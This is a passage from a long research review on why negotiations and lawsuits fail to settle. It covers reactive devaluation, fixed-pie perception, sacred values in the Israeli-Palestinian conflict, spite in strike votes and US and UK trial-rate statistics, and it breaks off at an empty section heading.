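Other differences between districts might also produce both the gap and the strikes. In a district between a rich suburb and a poor rural area, both parties have more extreme comparisons to choose from, and the right salary may also be hard to guess. Years of bad relations could have a similar effect. The study did not assign people to their roles at random, so it cannot exclude such causes.

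### Bargaining after one side has lost

A union that accepted a pay cut in one contract may think the employer owes it something in the next, while the employer regards the old contract as closed. Camerer and Loewenstein ran an early experiment on this in 1993. Buyers and sellers negotiated a sale, each knowing only their own reservation value, and every pair agreed. The experimenters then revealed both reservation values and had the same pairs negotiate the sale again. A significant share of pairs now failed to agree, although according to the private-information account, revealing the values should have made agreement easier. Many pairs had learned from the values that one of them had done badly in the first sale, and those people tried to recover their losses in the second.

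In that experiment, the people who got a poor first deal may have been worse negotiators. Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *The pernicious role of asymmetric history in negotiations*, therefore created the unequal history themselves. Pairs of people in Budapest earned a joint sum by answering quiz questions. In some pairs the whole sum went to the partner with more correct answers, and in others the partners shared it equally. Each pair then earned a second sum and had to agree how to split it. If they failed twice to agree, the sum shrank by a fifth and the experimenters divided the rest at random.

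Some of the unequal pairs stayed together for the second sum. Others were split up, and each loser was matched with a winner who had taken the money from someone else. In a later experiment with 257 pairs, Dezső and Loewenstein used coin tosses instead of quiz scores to decide who got paid for the first task. In some pairs, a single toss decided which partner was paid and which got nothing. In others, each partner had a separate toss, so one could win and the other lose without the winner having gained at the loser's expense.

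| Experiment | What happened in the first stage | Pairs | Failed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | One partner took everything, same partners again | 99 | 27.7% |
| 2015 | One person took everything, new partners | 58 | 8.6% |
| 2015 | Equal split, same partners again | 39 | 7.7% |
| 2019 | One toss paid one partner and not the other | 91 | 22% |
| 2019 | Separate tosses, one won and one lost | 75 | 7% |

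In both experiments, losing raised the failure rate only when the loser then negotiated with the person who had won at their expense. The amounts people brought into the second negotiation don't explain this, because losers and winners in the comparison pairs were just as unequal.

In the 2015 experiment, some unequal partners stayed together but did not agree in the first round. The losers among them then asked for 55% of the sum on average and the winners for 47%, together only 2% more than there was to divide. Failing to agree cost much more, since each side could expect only 40% on average from the random division of what remained. Yet 41% of these losers repeated their first demand in the last round, compared with 14% of the winners.

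The 2015 experiment did not measure what people thought was fair, so Dezső and Loewenstein asked players about this in 2019. Before the negotiation, each player estimated what neutral students would consider that player's fair share, and earned a bonus for coming close to the students' average. The bonus partly answers the objection about strategic statements, since it gave players a reason to answer truthfully. When one toss had decided both outcomes, losers thought they deserved 35% more than they had contributed to the second sum, while winners thought each partner should get back roughly what they had put in. Since the partners had contributed about equally, their claims added up to about 118% of the money, compared with about 106% when the tosses were separate.

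The neutral students thought losers should receive more than the losers themselves considered fair. Where one toss had decided both outcomes, they thought the loser should receive 54% more than he or she had contributed. On this evidence, the winners' view was the self-serving one. A split that the loser considered fair would also have satisfied a neutral observer, but the winner would still have felt cheated. Splitting the difference between two sincere claims would not give a neutral answer in a dispute like this.

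Not every experiment finds such a bias. Dezső and colleagues mention a 2005 study in which Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl had people bargain over a joint product and found no sign that they adopted whichever fairness ideal suited them. The 2019 experiment suggests that the bias disappears when both partners have won the first task or both have lost it. Players in those pairs thought they deserved almost exactly what they had contributed to the second sum, and the neutral students agreed. Those players had no past loss to argue about, so they had only one obvious standard of fairness to apply.

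## The view that people misjudge the other side's offers and interests

A negotiator who forecasts the verdict well and asks only for a fair share can still misjudge the other side. They may undervalue a good offer because of who made it (reactive devaluation), or miss a trade that both sides would prefer because they assume the two sides' interests are directly opposed (the fixed-pie perception).

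### Rating a proposal by its author

Much of the research on reactive devaluation began with Lee Ross, a psychologist at Stanford University. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes the best-known experiment, from the last years of the Cold War. Researchers asked American passers-by to judge a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. The plan was always the same, but some people were told it came from President Reagan, some from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and some from a group of unnamed analysts. Of those who thought it was Reagan's, 90% said it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly, compared with 80% for the analysts and 44% for Gorbachev. If the analysts' version is the baseline, Reagan's name raised the figure by 10 percentage points and Gorbachev's lowered it by 36, so most of the gap between the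 two leaders came from distrust of the opponent.

Ross and his colleagues also studied a dispute on their own campus, where students wanted Stanford to sell its shares in companies doing business in South Africa under apartheid. Students compared two partial measures. One would immediately sell the shares in companies that dealt with the South African police or army. The other would sell all the shares later unless the country had made progress in ending apartheid. Students thought less of whichever plan they believed the university was about to adopt. They also rated a plan lower after the university offered it than before. Only the university could have proposed either plan, so distrust of the proposer can't be the whole explanation. Offering a plan seems to have made it less attractive.

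These early experiments are often cited but thinly documented. In a 1991 article, Ross and Constance Stillinger listed the main report on them as a manuscript under review at a psychology journal. *Relational Barriers* (Bland and Ross, 2008) still referred readers to the 1995 book chapter.

A later test used real peace plans. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) gave Israeli Jews a plan that Israelis had written. Those who thought it came from the Palestinians rated it lower than those who thought it came from their own government. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs read a Palestinian plan, and each group rated it lower when the researchers credited it to the other side.

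The same study divided Jewish Israelis by their politics. Jewish "hawks", who oppose giving up land, thought a plan from Israel's dovish government was bad for their people and good for the other side. Arab participants also thought it was bad for their people, but Jewish "doves" did not think it was bad for theirs. The hawks therefore distrusted a government of their own country whose aims they did not share, so people's distrust of a proposal does not depend on nationality alone.

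### What an offer reveals about its own worth

An opponent's willingness to offer something is evidence about what it is worth. Suppose an employer offers a union a profit-sharing plan that will pay each worker either $100 or $20 a month, depending on profits that only the employer can forecast. The union thinks the two amounts are equally likely, so before any offer it values the plan at $60. Suppose also that all employers who expect to pay $20 would offer the plan, but only a quarter of those who expect to pay $100 would. Of 80 employers, half of each type, 40 would offer a plan that pays $20 and 10 would offer one that pays $100. The offered plans are therefore worth $36 on average, and the union is right to lower its valuation by $24 when the employer makes the offer. It would have no reason to do so if the plan came from a mediator who knew nothing about the firm's profits.

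A cash offer can change what the other side will accept, even though its value is definite. In the earlier $100,000 lawsuit, a plaintiff who puts the chance of winning at 60% should accept $45,000 or more. If the defendant opens with $50,000, the plaintiff may conclude that the defendant has seen damaging evidence and raise the estimate to 70%. The plaintiff's minimum is then $55,000, so the $50,000 offer is too low, though it would have been enough from anyone else.

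Most of the experiments above are open to this interpretation. Gorbachev knew how many missiles the Soviets had and passers-by did not, so they had some reason to wonder why he liked the plan. Israeli hawks had a similar reason to doubt a government that was more willing than they were to give up land. In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether people read the terms of a plan differently depending on its author. A phrase like "secure borders" may mean different things in an Israeli plan and a Palestinian one, so a careful reader would take the author into account.

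Changing the name on a proposal therefore shows that the name matters, but not that people overreact to it. To show overreaction, an experiment must remove the information that the name carries. One way is to tell people exactly what each offer will pay them, so that knowing who made it tells them nothing more about its value. Some researchers think Maoz and colleagues came close to this because the plans they used were fairly clear. But even a clear peace plan doesn't tell people whether the other side will keep to it.

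Another way is to have the offer come from someone who has no reason to harm the other party. Ross, working with Mark Lepper and others, reported in 1994 that people devalued offers even from a party they did not see as an opponent. This is harder to explain as caution, though a friendly party's concession may also be worth little. A third design would let a coin decide which of two concessions the other side must offer, and tell the participants so. If people still preferred the concession that was not chosen, a sensible inference about the other side's motives could not be the reason. The first campus study was close to this design, because the experimenters chose which plan to credit to the university, but the students believed the university had made the choice.

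Without such tests, the arithmetic gives only a rough guide. In the profit-sharing example, the union should mark the plan down by 40%, so marking it down by 70% would be an overreaction. The experiments on arms control and peace plans have no equivalent benchmark, because nobody knows how much Gorbachev's support should have counted against the cuts.

Reactive devaluation may also arise because negotiators underestimate how much the other side gives up when it makes a concession, as De Dreu (2014) argues in a review of negotiation research. They see no need to return a concession that looks small, and the other side, which sees it as a large sacrifice, feels cheated. Bland and Ross, drawing on their work with Israelis, Palestinians and the two communities in Northern Ireland, advise each side to make its losses visible, because people accept their own losses more readily when they can see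 that the other side's are real. That advice comes from their experience as go-betweens and not from a controlled comparison.

### Later tests in live conflicts

People can judge a proposal by how their opponents react to it, just as they can judge it by who made it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews read a press report about a concession that Israel had proposed. Some read that the Palestinians had accepted it and others that they had rejected it. Participants rated the concession more favourably when told that the Palestinians had rejected it.

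A telephone experiment with 450 Israelis in the spring of 2006 did not find this pattern. Interviewers asked about the Geneva Accords, a draft peace agreement that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations had negotiated. They asked people to imagine that polls showed most Palestinians supporting the accords, that polls showed most opposing them, or that no poll figures existed. They did the same for Israeli opinion. Palestinian opinion made no detectable difference to whether people thought the accords were good for Israel or would vote for them. Israeli opinion affected both, and 57% of participants said they would vote for the accords when most Israelis supposedly supported them, compared with 39% when most supposedly opposed them.

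The missing effect is only weak evidence that Israelis ignored what Palestinians wanted, because the imaginary polls barely changed their beliefs. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' agreement that most Palestinians supported the accords was 3.5 after a favourable poll and 3.0 after an unfavourable one. A poll might also matter less than a plan's author because the negotiator who drafts a clause knows what is hidden in it, while members of the public who tell a pollster they like it may know no more than the participant does.

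Participants did seem to care whether the two sides felt the same way about the accords. When told that both publics supported them, that both opposed them, or that no figures existed for either, 55% would vote in favour. When told that the two publics differed, 46% would. Even when told that majorities on both sides were against the accords, 52% would vote for them. Participants thought a balanced agreement was more likely to be carried out, and this belief accounted for the difference in votes. The nine-point gap could be due to chance, since a gap that large would appear a little under 7% of the time in a sample this size if there were no real difference.

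In a war, a trusted leader's endorsement may do little to win support for concessions. Good Authority's *Ukrainians don't think much of Putin's peace plan* reports an experiment in which some Ukrainians read a statement by President Zelenskyy in favour of compromise. The statement made virtually no difference to how acceptable they found various territorial concessions. An online version in 2022, when Zelenskyy was very popular, gave similar results. Neither version attributed a proposal to Russia, so they don't test reactive devaluation. They do cast doubt on an idea that people might take from the arms survey, that a proposal will gain support if their own leader presents it. In that survey, attributing the proposal to Reagan instead of analysts raised support by only 10 points, from 80%, and most passers-by had little personal stake in the subject.

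### Overlooking a trade

The American congressman Floyd Spence reasoned about the arms-limitation talks with the Soviet Union that the Russians would accept only a treaty that was good for them, and that such a treaty could not be good for the United States. The first claim is the sensible inference described above, and the second is the fixed-pie perception. Together they rule out any treaty, including one that would have made both countries safer.

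De Dreu illustrates the alternative with a landowner and the owner of a hotel chain who wants to build on the land. The landowner cares most about long-term risk and the hotel owner about speed. To put figures on it, suppose they have agreed on a price but not on who pays if the soil turns out to be polluted, or on whether the land changes hands now or in a year. Avoiding the pollution risk is worth $60,000 to the landowner and $20,000 to the hotel owner. Waiting a year is worth $20,000 to the landowner, and getting the land now is worth $60,000 to the hotel owner.

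| Terms | Landowner's gain | Hotel owner's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They split both issues down the middle | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Hotel owner takes the risk and gets the land now | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Landowner keeps the risk and hands over in a year | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

The landowner and the hotel owner each want to win on both issues, so their interests seem opposed. Splitting the difference on each seems fair and costs each of them $20,000. To do better, each must learn which issue matters more to the other. According to De Dreu, people who don't know this tend to assume that the other side values each issue as much as they do. The landowner would then think that a year's delay cost the hotel owner only $20,000, and would see no point in offering an early date in exchange for a large concession.

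Sometimes the parties want the same thing and still fail to get it. Suppose both would like the sale completed in April, but each assumes the other wants it in January. Each may offer February as a concession, and they agree on it. Researchers call this a lose-lose agreement, because both sides would have preferred another one that was available. In 1996 Leigh Thompson and Dennis Hrebec pooled 32 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. About half the time, negotiators failed to make use of interests they shared, and about a fifth of the time they reached a lose-lose agreement. The experimenters had built the shared interests into these exercises, so the figures measure how often people miss shared interests when they exist, not how often they exist in real negotiations.

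De Dreu recommends that negotiators tell each other honestly which issues matter most and make offers that cover several issues at once. If the landowner and the hotel owner settle the pollution question first and the date afterwards, each will probably compromise on pollution before finding out what it could have gained on the date in exchange. But a hotel owner who admits that an early handover is worth $60,000 may find that the landowner reopens the price. So some negotiators who seem to miss a trade may be reluctant to reveal what they would pay for it.

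De Dreu cites a meta-analysis he did with two colleagues, which found that negotiators reached more mutually beneficial agreements when they cared about the other side's outcome as well as their own. Both concerns were necessary. Someone who only wants to be accommodating may accept the halfway split at once, and someone who only wants to win has little interest in what the other side needs. Ambitious goals and good outside alternatives strengthened people's concern for their own outcome, while expecting to deal with the same person again strengthened their concern for the other side's. In experiments published in 2000, De Dreu and others found that negotiators were more likely to give up the fixed-pie assumption when they expected to have to explain how they had bargained.

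### When a missed trade ends the talks

The fixed-pie perception mostly harms people in agreements they sign. It prevents agreement only when the compromise they can see is worse for them than no deal. Suppose the landowner and the hotel owner consider only the halfway split, worth $40,000 to each, and miss the trade, worth $60,000 to each. If the landowner could gain $50,000 by selling to someone else, and the hotel owner could gain $50,000 by building elsewhere, both will walk away, and each will gain $10,000 less than the trade would have brought. If their alternatives were worth only $30,000 each, they would sign the halfway deal, and each would gain $20,000 less. The error can therefore cost more when it leads to a poor deal than when it leads to no deal.

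An impasse of this kind is easy to mistake for an efficient one, in which no deal would have left both sides better off. Both parties can truthfully report that the best offer they received was worse than their alternative, so a researcher who knows only the offers would conclude that no such deal existed.

There is much less evidence that misjudging the other side makes people break off talks than that it leads them to sign poor agreements. One of the closer tests is a 2002 national survey of 550 Israeli Jewish adults, reported by Maoz and McCauley in *Psychological correlates of support for compromise*. People were more opposed to compromise if they thought any improvement for the Palestinians must come at Israel's expense. However, the survey measured opinions, not decisions in a negotiation, and the causation could run either way. People who already oppose giving up land may be inclined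 to describe the conflict as one that only one side can win.

The strike records are ambiguous too. Card found that American manufacturers had fewer strikes when talks covered fewer issues. If unions and employers were good at trading one issue for another, talks over a full contract should be easier to settle than talks over wages alone, because they offer more to trade. Missed trades could explain Card's finding, but so could his own explanation, that the two sides have less to learn about each other when they negotiate over fewer issues. Talks over wages alone may also have had less at stake.

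Expecting a tough opponent can even make a deal easier to reach. De Dreu describes experiments in which negotiators who expected a competitive counterpart set lower limits and opened with more modest claims. Their counterparts then demanded more. A negotiator who wrongly expects toughness can end up with a bad price, but the lower limit widens the range of deals both sides would accept.

Loss framing has a more direct link to failed talks. A union that would accept $28 an hour and hopes for $32 can see an offer of $30 as a gain of $2 over its minimum or a loss of $2 from what it hoped for. De Dreu's review reports that people rejected offers presented as losses more often than identical offers presented as gains. People who saw losses also demanded more, conceded less and reached fewer agreements. The review doesn't give the size of these effects, so it doesn't show how many failures to agree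 come from framing. Unlike the fixed-pie perception, which is a mistake about what the other side wants, loss framing can end talks even when both sides understand each other's priorities.

Bland and Ross describe how a fixed pie can become real. Negotiators often settle the easier questions first, hoping that early progress will build trust. If the remaining issue is one on which any gain for one side is a loss for the other, the side that gives way can no longer receive a large concession on something else in return. Bland and Ross had seen Israeli and Palestinian moderates agree in principle that East Jerusalem would be the capital of a Palestinian state. When the same people discussed how Palestinians from the West Bank would reach the Haram al-Sharif without weakening Israeli security, it became clear how far apart they still were. To trade that issue against others, they would have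 had to keep some of the others open.

A direct test of whether misreading the other side causes impasse would need a record of what each party believed about the other, in talks that failed as well as talks that succeeded. In *KODIS* (2025), a collection of simulated disputes between people from many cultures, participants rank the issues by importance to themselves after each dispute and then guess their partner's ranking. The distance between the guess and the partner's real preferences shows how well they understood their partner. But pairs who settled may have learned more about each other while they talked. The test would need guesses made before bargaining starts, like the fairness judgments in Thompson and Loewenstein's simulated strikes.

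## The view that sacred values, identity and anger block agreement

On the view that sacred values, identity and anger block agreement, some people who refuse a deal are not weighing gains at all, so offering them more money achieves nothing or makes them angrier. This would be true even if the negotiator knew exactly what they wanted. Most of the explanations so far imply instead that a good enough offer would end the dispute. Refusing money for these reasons leads to impasse only where both sides would have accepted other terms, such as an apology.

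### Taboo trade-offs

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so its members must not trade it for ordinary goods or even compare it with them. Paying a cleaner is a routine trade-off, exchanging something sacred for money is a taboo one, and choosing between two sacred things, such as two lives, is a tragic one.

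Their argument rests on identity: a father who works out a fair price for his child has failed as a father, even if he then declines to sell. To test this, they asked 228 people to judge a hospital director who must decide whether Johnny, a five-year-old boy, gets a liver transplant. In one version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the other, the only available liver could go to Johnny or to another sick boy. Some people read that the director decided quickly, and others that he thought for a long time. The table gives their average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

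| The director's choice | Decided quickly | Thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny, gives up the $1 million | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keeps the $1 million for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saves Johnny, not the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Saves the other boy, not Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

When a hospital director saved a boy's life at the hospital's expense, people were angrier with him if he had hesitated first. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they were less angry if he had thought about it for a long time.

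Political leaders may fear the same reaction if they are seen discussing a price. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025) repeats a report that Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat said at Camp David that "a billion Muslims will never forgive me" if he settled for less than full sovereignty in East Jerusalem. A leader with that fear might reject terms he would privately accept. But a leader without that fear could say the same thing to convince the other side that he can't give way.

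People also disagree about which trades are taboo. In another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, students from political groups judged the sale of things such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly were. A negotiator can therefore offend the other side with a proposal he considers ordinary.

### Money and gestures in peace proposals

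The best-known evidence that offering money can backfire comes from surveys in the West Bank and Gaza. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, questioned 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with the Islamist movements Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They randomly assigned a third of each group to hear a peace deal with a painful compromise, a third to hear the same deal with a material benefit added, and a third to hear it with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each group judged two such deals, one of which appears below.

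| Group | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
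| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Everyone in the surveys opposed the compromises. Some, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, said they would never accept them, however great the benefit to their people. These absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

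The added benefit reduced anger and support for violence among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists. The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would react with intense anger and disgust, so if 20% would otherwise have done so, about 11% would after the concession. They also halved the odds that a refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack, and cut the odds of strong support for violence among settlers by three quarters.

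As the previous section described, an offer can be a sign that the deal is worth less than it seems, and a billion dollars a year might suggest that the compromise is a very large sacrifice. But people who were not absolutists could have drawn the same conclusion, and they became less hostile. The symbolic concessions might have worked by making the other side seem more trustworthy, but Ginges and colleagues found that the concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully.

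Their data show less about whether anyone would sign a deal. The deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured anger and support for violence, so a settler who was less angry might still have voted against the deal. They used one-tailed tests, which make a result in the predicted direction easier to call significant. Even so, the average drop in settlers' support for violence was only borderline significant. Some of the concessions may also have had practical value. A Palestinian promise to drop all claims of return could protect Israel from later demands, even if the deal already let no refugees in.

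In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod defend the approach by noting that it surveyed random samples of the people in the conflict, whereas earlier research mostly used American college students. They also interviewed leaders. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said in a 2006 interview that Israel should apologise for 1948, "and then we can talk about negotiating over our right of return". If he meant it, he was willing to discuss a value that most refugees in the survey called non-negotiable, provided Israel apologised first.

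### Anger over ordinary money

People also turn down money when nothing sacred is at stake. In the ultimatum game, a standard laboratory experiment, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, yet the second player often rejects a small share. That player has no private information to discover or verdict to forecast.

In 1993 the economist Matthew Rabin proposed a theory to explain such behaviour, in which people will pay to hurt someone who has treated them badly, as long as it does not cost too much. Brunnschweiler, Jennings and MacKenzie, in *Rebellion against Reason?*, apply it to wages. Suppose a worker produces revenue p, the firm offers a wage, and a strike would leave both with nothing. In their model, the lowest wage that a lone worker accepts is

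p / (2p + 1)

If p is 1, she holds out for a third of the revenue. If p is 10, she accepts 0.48, less than a twentieth of the revenue. The satisfaction of punishing the firm is limited, so it matters less as the money grows. This fits the Swiss experiment described earlier, in which every pair that bargained over the larger sum agreed.

In this model, a firm that knows exactly how resentful its workers are raises its offer just enough to avoid a strike, so angry workers end up better paid than placid ones would be. Talks fail when the firm underestimates the anger. The theory is therefore partly a private-information theory, but here the workers hold the private information, not the employer.

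Anger can reduce what the parties gain even when they reach a deal. Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, cite a 1997 finding by Keith Allred and others that angry negotiators achieved smaller joint gains than negotiators in a better mood. The angry negotiators may have been less willing to look for trades like the landowner's and the hotel owner's.

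### Voting to strike

Even if spite weakens as the stakes rise, it could still cause strikes, which can cost workers weeks of pay. The economist Amihai Glazer offered an explanation in 1992. Suppose a strike would cost a union member $2,000 more than it would win her, and she values the satisfaction of voting to punish the employer at $50. If the decision were hers alone, she would vote against striking. But if her vote has a one in a hundred chance of deciding the ballot, voting yes costs her only $20 on average, so she votes yes. If her colleagues reason the same way, the union strikes and each of them loses $2,000.

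Brunnschweiler and colleagues combine this with Rabin's theory. If members get full satisfaction from the vote itself, whatever the result, the lowest wage that avoids a strike is

p / (2pd + 1)

where d is the chance that one vote decides the ballot. With revenue of 10 per worker, the lone worker's minimum of 0.48 rises to 3.3 when d is one in ten, and to 8.3 when d is one in a hundred. If only half of the satisfaction comes from the vote itself, the last figure is about 7.2. An employer who expects that and offers 7.2 will face a strike if the members turn out to care more.

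They tested the theory on a survey of 2,295 British workplaces in 2004. In workplaces that had had a strike in the past year, an average of 71% of staff belonged to a union, compared with 14% elsewhere. A gap is unsurprising, since a workplace with few union members can hardly hold a strike. They allowed for industry, size, recent disputes and several signs of how much workers knew about profits, such as whether the firm was listed on the stock market. Each extra percentage point of union membership still raised the odds of a strike by about 2%, but that estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

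The share of staff in a union is a weak measure of expressive voting. A well-supported union can also strike more effectively, which gives its members a practical reason to vote yes. The theory also depends on the number of voters. A workshop with ten workers, all in the union, has a higher share than a factory where 400 of 2,000 belong, but each vote in the workshop is far more likely to decide the ballot. A more direct test compared how much managers and union representatives trusted each other, and assumed that managers had misread the members' mood if the two levels of trust differed. Such differences were no more common where there had been a strike.

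Brunnschweiler and colleagues add two disputes in which, they argue, both sides already knew the finances. Chicago's teachers struck for seven school days in 2012 although they had agreed with the city on a pay rise. The head of their national union said the teachers felt "completely disrespected". A British Airways dispute that began in 2009 ended in 2011, soon after the airline replaced its combative chief executive. Both cases have other explanations. The Chicago dispute was also about teacher evaluations that affected pay and layoffs, and British Airways' new chief executive may have offered better terms.

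### Principles that give way

A union or government that calls something sacred may be bluffing to get a better deal. Tenbrunsel and colleagues also describe "pseudo-sacred" issues, which fall between bluff and conviction because people treat them as sacred only when they can do so without losing much. They tested this with 212 business students who negotiated in pairs, one for a logging company and the other for a Native American tribe that held the forest sacred. The two sides had to settle how many of four groves the company would cut, by what method, and how many educational facilities it would pay for.

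Half the students first wrote a passionate essay about the principles at stake, and the others wrote an ordinary plan. If talks failed, the case would go to court. In some pairs each side thought it had a 75% chance of winning in court, and in the others each thought it had only a 25% chance.

| | Essay on principles | Ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides confident about court | 21% failed to agree | 4% failed to agree |
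| Both sides worried about court | 0% failed to agree | 8% failed to agree |

When confident pairs failed to agree, both students missed a better result by their own score sheets. If the company had taken only the most valuable trees from all four groves and paid for four educational facilities, it would have made $2.2 million instead of the $1 million it expected from court, and the tribe would have lost 320 points instead of an expected 1,000. The difference between 21% and 4% is about five pairs against one, so it is less certain than it looks. Among the worried pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

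Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that people stand on principle when they have a good alternative to a deal. But the land was not sacred to the students in the study, and their score sheets already listed how many points it was worth. Giving way also doesn't prove that a value was insincere. If a tribe will probably lose in court and the company would then clear all four groves, someone who truly holds the forest sacred might let the company cut one grove to save the other three, which is a tragic trade-off rather than a taboo one.

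Some people also state absolute rules without having thought about the exceptions. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) weakened some values that people had said no one should ever trade by asking them to think of counterexamples. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* repeats a description of such values as "strong opinions, weakly held". In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade once someone describes it as a routine or tragic one.

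Redescription has limits, however. In the settlers' second deal, Israel would recognise the legitimacy of the refugees' right of return, and the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free from war and terrorism. This benefit made absolutists angrier, even though it offered safety as well as wealth.

### Telling a held value from a posed one

Someone who is bluffing should welcome a higher offer, even if he hides it, and care little about a gesture that brings him nothing. The absolutists in the West Bank and Gaza reacted in the opposite way, which suggests that most of them meant what they said. Survey respondents also have less to gain from bluffing than negotiators do. But they risk nothing by exaggerating, and Tetlock and colleagues warn that people's actual choices may contradict what their community proclaims.

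How someone reaches a refusal may help to distinguish the two. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, argue that a sacred value can make a choice easier, because the person rules out the trade without weighing it. In their two experiments, how difficult people found a decision and how bad they felt about it did not rise and fall together. A quick but upset refusal would therefore point to a sincerely held value, though a practised negotiator could fake this reaction. Brain activity is harder to fake, and the review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* describes two scanning studies that found less activity in regions linked to weighing costs when people considered fighting and dying for sacred values. But both studies recruited people with extreme views, so they provide little evidence about ordinary voters or union members.

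Accepting losses to uphold a value is stronger evidence that the value is sincerely held. The former Israeli general Isaac Ben Israel argued in 2006 that refusing to recognise Israel must be one of Hamas's core values, because its government had accepted an international boycott and left its workers unpaid. But Hamas might have accepted these losses to look unyielding in later talks, much as a union may strike to protect its reputation.

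Most sides in a conflict include both absolutists and people who would trade. *What Sustains Wars*, a recent defence of the sacred-values view, predicts that business-like negotiation would probably fail in the most intractable conflicts, but accepts that calculation may also play a large part in struggles over power and resources. In the spring of 2022, Cavatorta and colleagues had representative samples of 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis rank possible peace deals. For each of eight issues, including settlements, Jerusalem and holy sites, a deal either changed or kept the current arrangements. The researchers estimated that both publics, on average, preferred 55 of the 256 possible deals to the status quo.

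All 55 included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people. Israelis valued this more than any other change, although it would bring them no land or money, which fits the idea that symbolic concessions matter. The deal with the largest joint gains left settlement building and the status of Jerusalem unchanged.

The method assumes that people are willing to trade one issue for another, and averages can hide those who are not. A quarter of the Israelis ranked the status quo above every deal they saw. Among Israelis who had been victims of the conflict or knew a victim, fewer than 30 deals were preferred to the status quo, compared with 99 among the rest. Respondents ranked the deals before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, so the number of deals that both publics would prefer may have changed since.

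## Which lawsuits reach trial and what their outcomes say about the cause

Economists and lawyers study which lawsuits reach trial and who wins them to work out why some fail to settle. If trials happen because the two sides expect different outcomes, most cases tried should be close ones. If they happen because one side has private information, that side should win more often than it would if every dispute went to trial. These predictions are hard to test even though court records cover millions of cases, because very few cases reach trial and the records contain little about the rest.

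### Trial rates

American federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,681 of them reached trial, a rate of 0.4% according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. In 1990 the rate was about ten times as high. The figures below come from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* and cover years ending in September, except for 1990, which ended in June.

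| Year | Civil cases closed | Cases that reached trial | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 213,429 | 9,263 | 4.3% |
| 1995 | 229,325 | 7,443 | 3.2% |
| 2005 | 270,973 | 3,899 | 1.4% |
| 2015 | 274,362 | 2,968 | 1.1% |
| 2020 | 270,902 | 1,365 | 0.5% |
| 2025 | 407,379 | 1,681 | 0.4% |

The courts closed nearly twice as many cases in 2025 as in 1990 but held less than a fifth as many trials. The share of cases reaching trial recovered to 0.7% in 2022 and 2023, then fell again. Part of the latest fall comes from one category of personal-injury claims between people from different states, which made up 162,125 of the cases closed in 2025 and produced 115 trials. Without that category, the 2025 rate would be 0.64%. The rate also varies by subject. It was 6.2% for patent cases over applications to sell generic drugs, compared with about 0.06% (4 of 7,269) for cases about Social Security disability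 insurance.

Juries decide very few civil cases in state courts. *How Low Can They Go?*, from the advocacy group Center for Justice & Democracy, compiles 2024 figures from the states that publish them. Juries decided at most 0.28% of all civil cases in any of these states, and at most 2.3% of tort cases (claims for injury or other harm). These figures exclude trials before a judge alone, so they are not comparable with the federal rate. Hannaford-Agor and Moffett (2023) report in *Volume and Frequency of Jury Trials in State Courts* that civil jury trials in state courts fell by 32% between 1976 and 2002. They estimate that state jury trials of all kinds, including criminal ones, fell from 148,558 in 2007 to 125,222 in 2019, before the pandemic cut the number much further.

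In England and Wales the county courts received 1,938,000 claims in 2025 and held 54,000 trials, or about 2.8 trials per 100 claims. This rate is approximate because some of the trials came from claims filed earlier. The barrister Gordon Exall reported a figure of about 3% in 2014, so there is little sign of a decline like the American one over that period. Between April and June 2026 the courts received 571,250 new claims, the most in any quarter since 2009 (Legal Futures, *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*, 2026), while the number of trials fell by 10%, to 12,000 (Law Gazette, 2026).

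### Cases that neither settle nor reach trial

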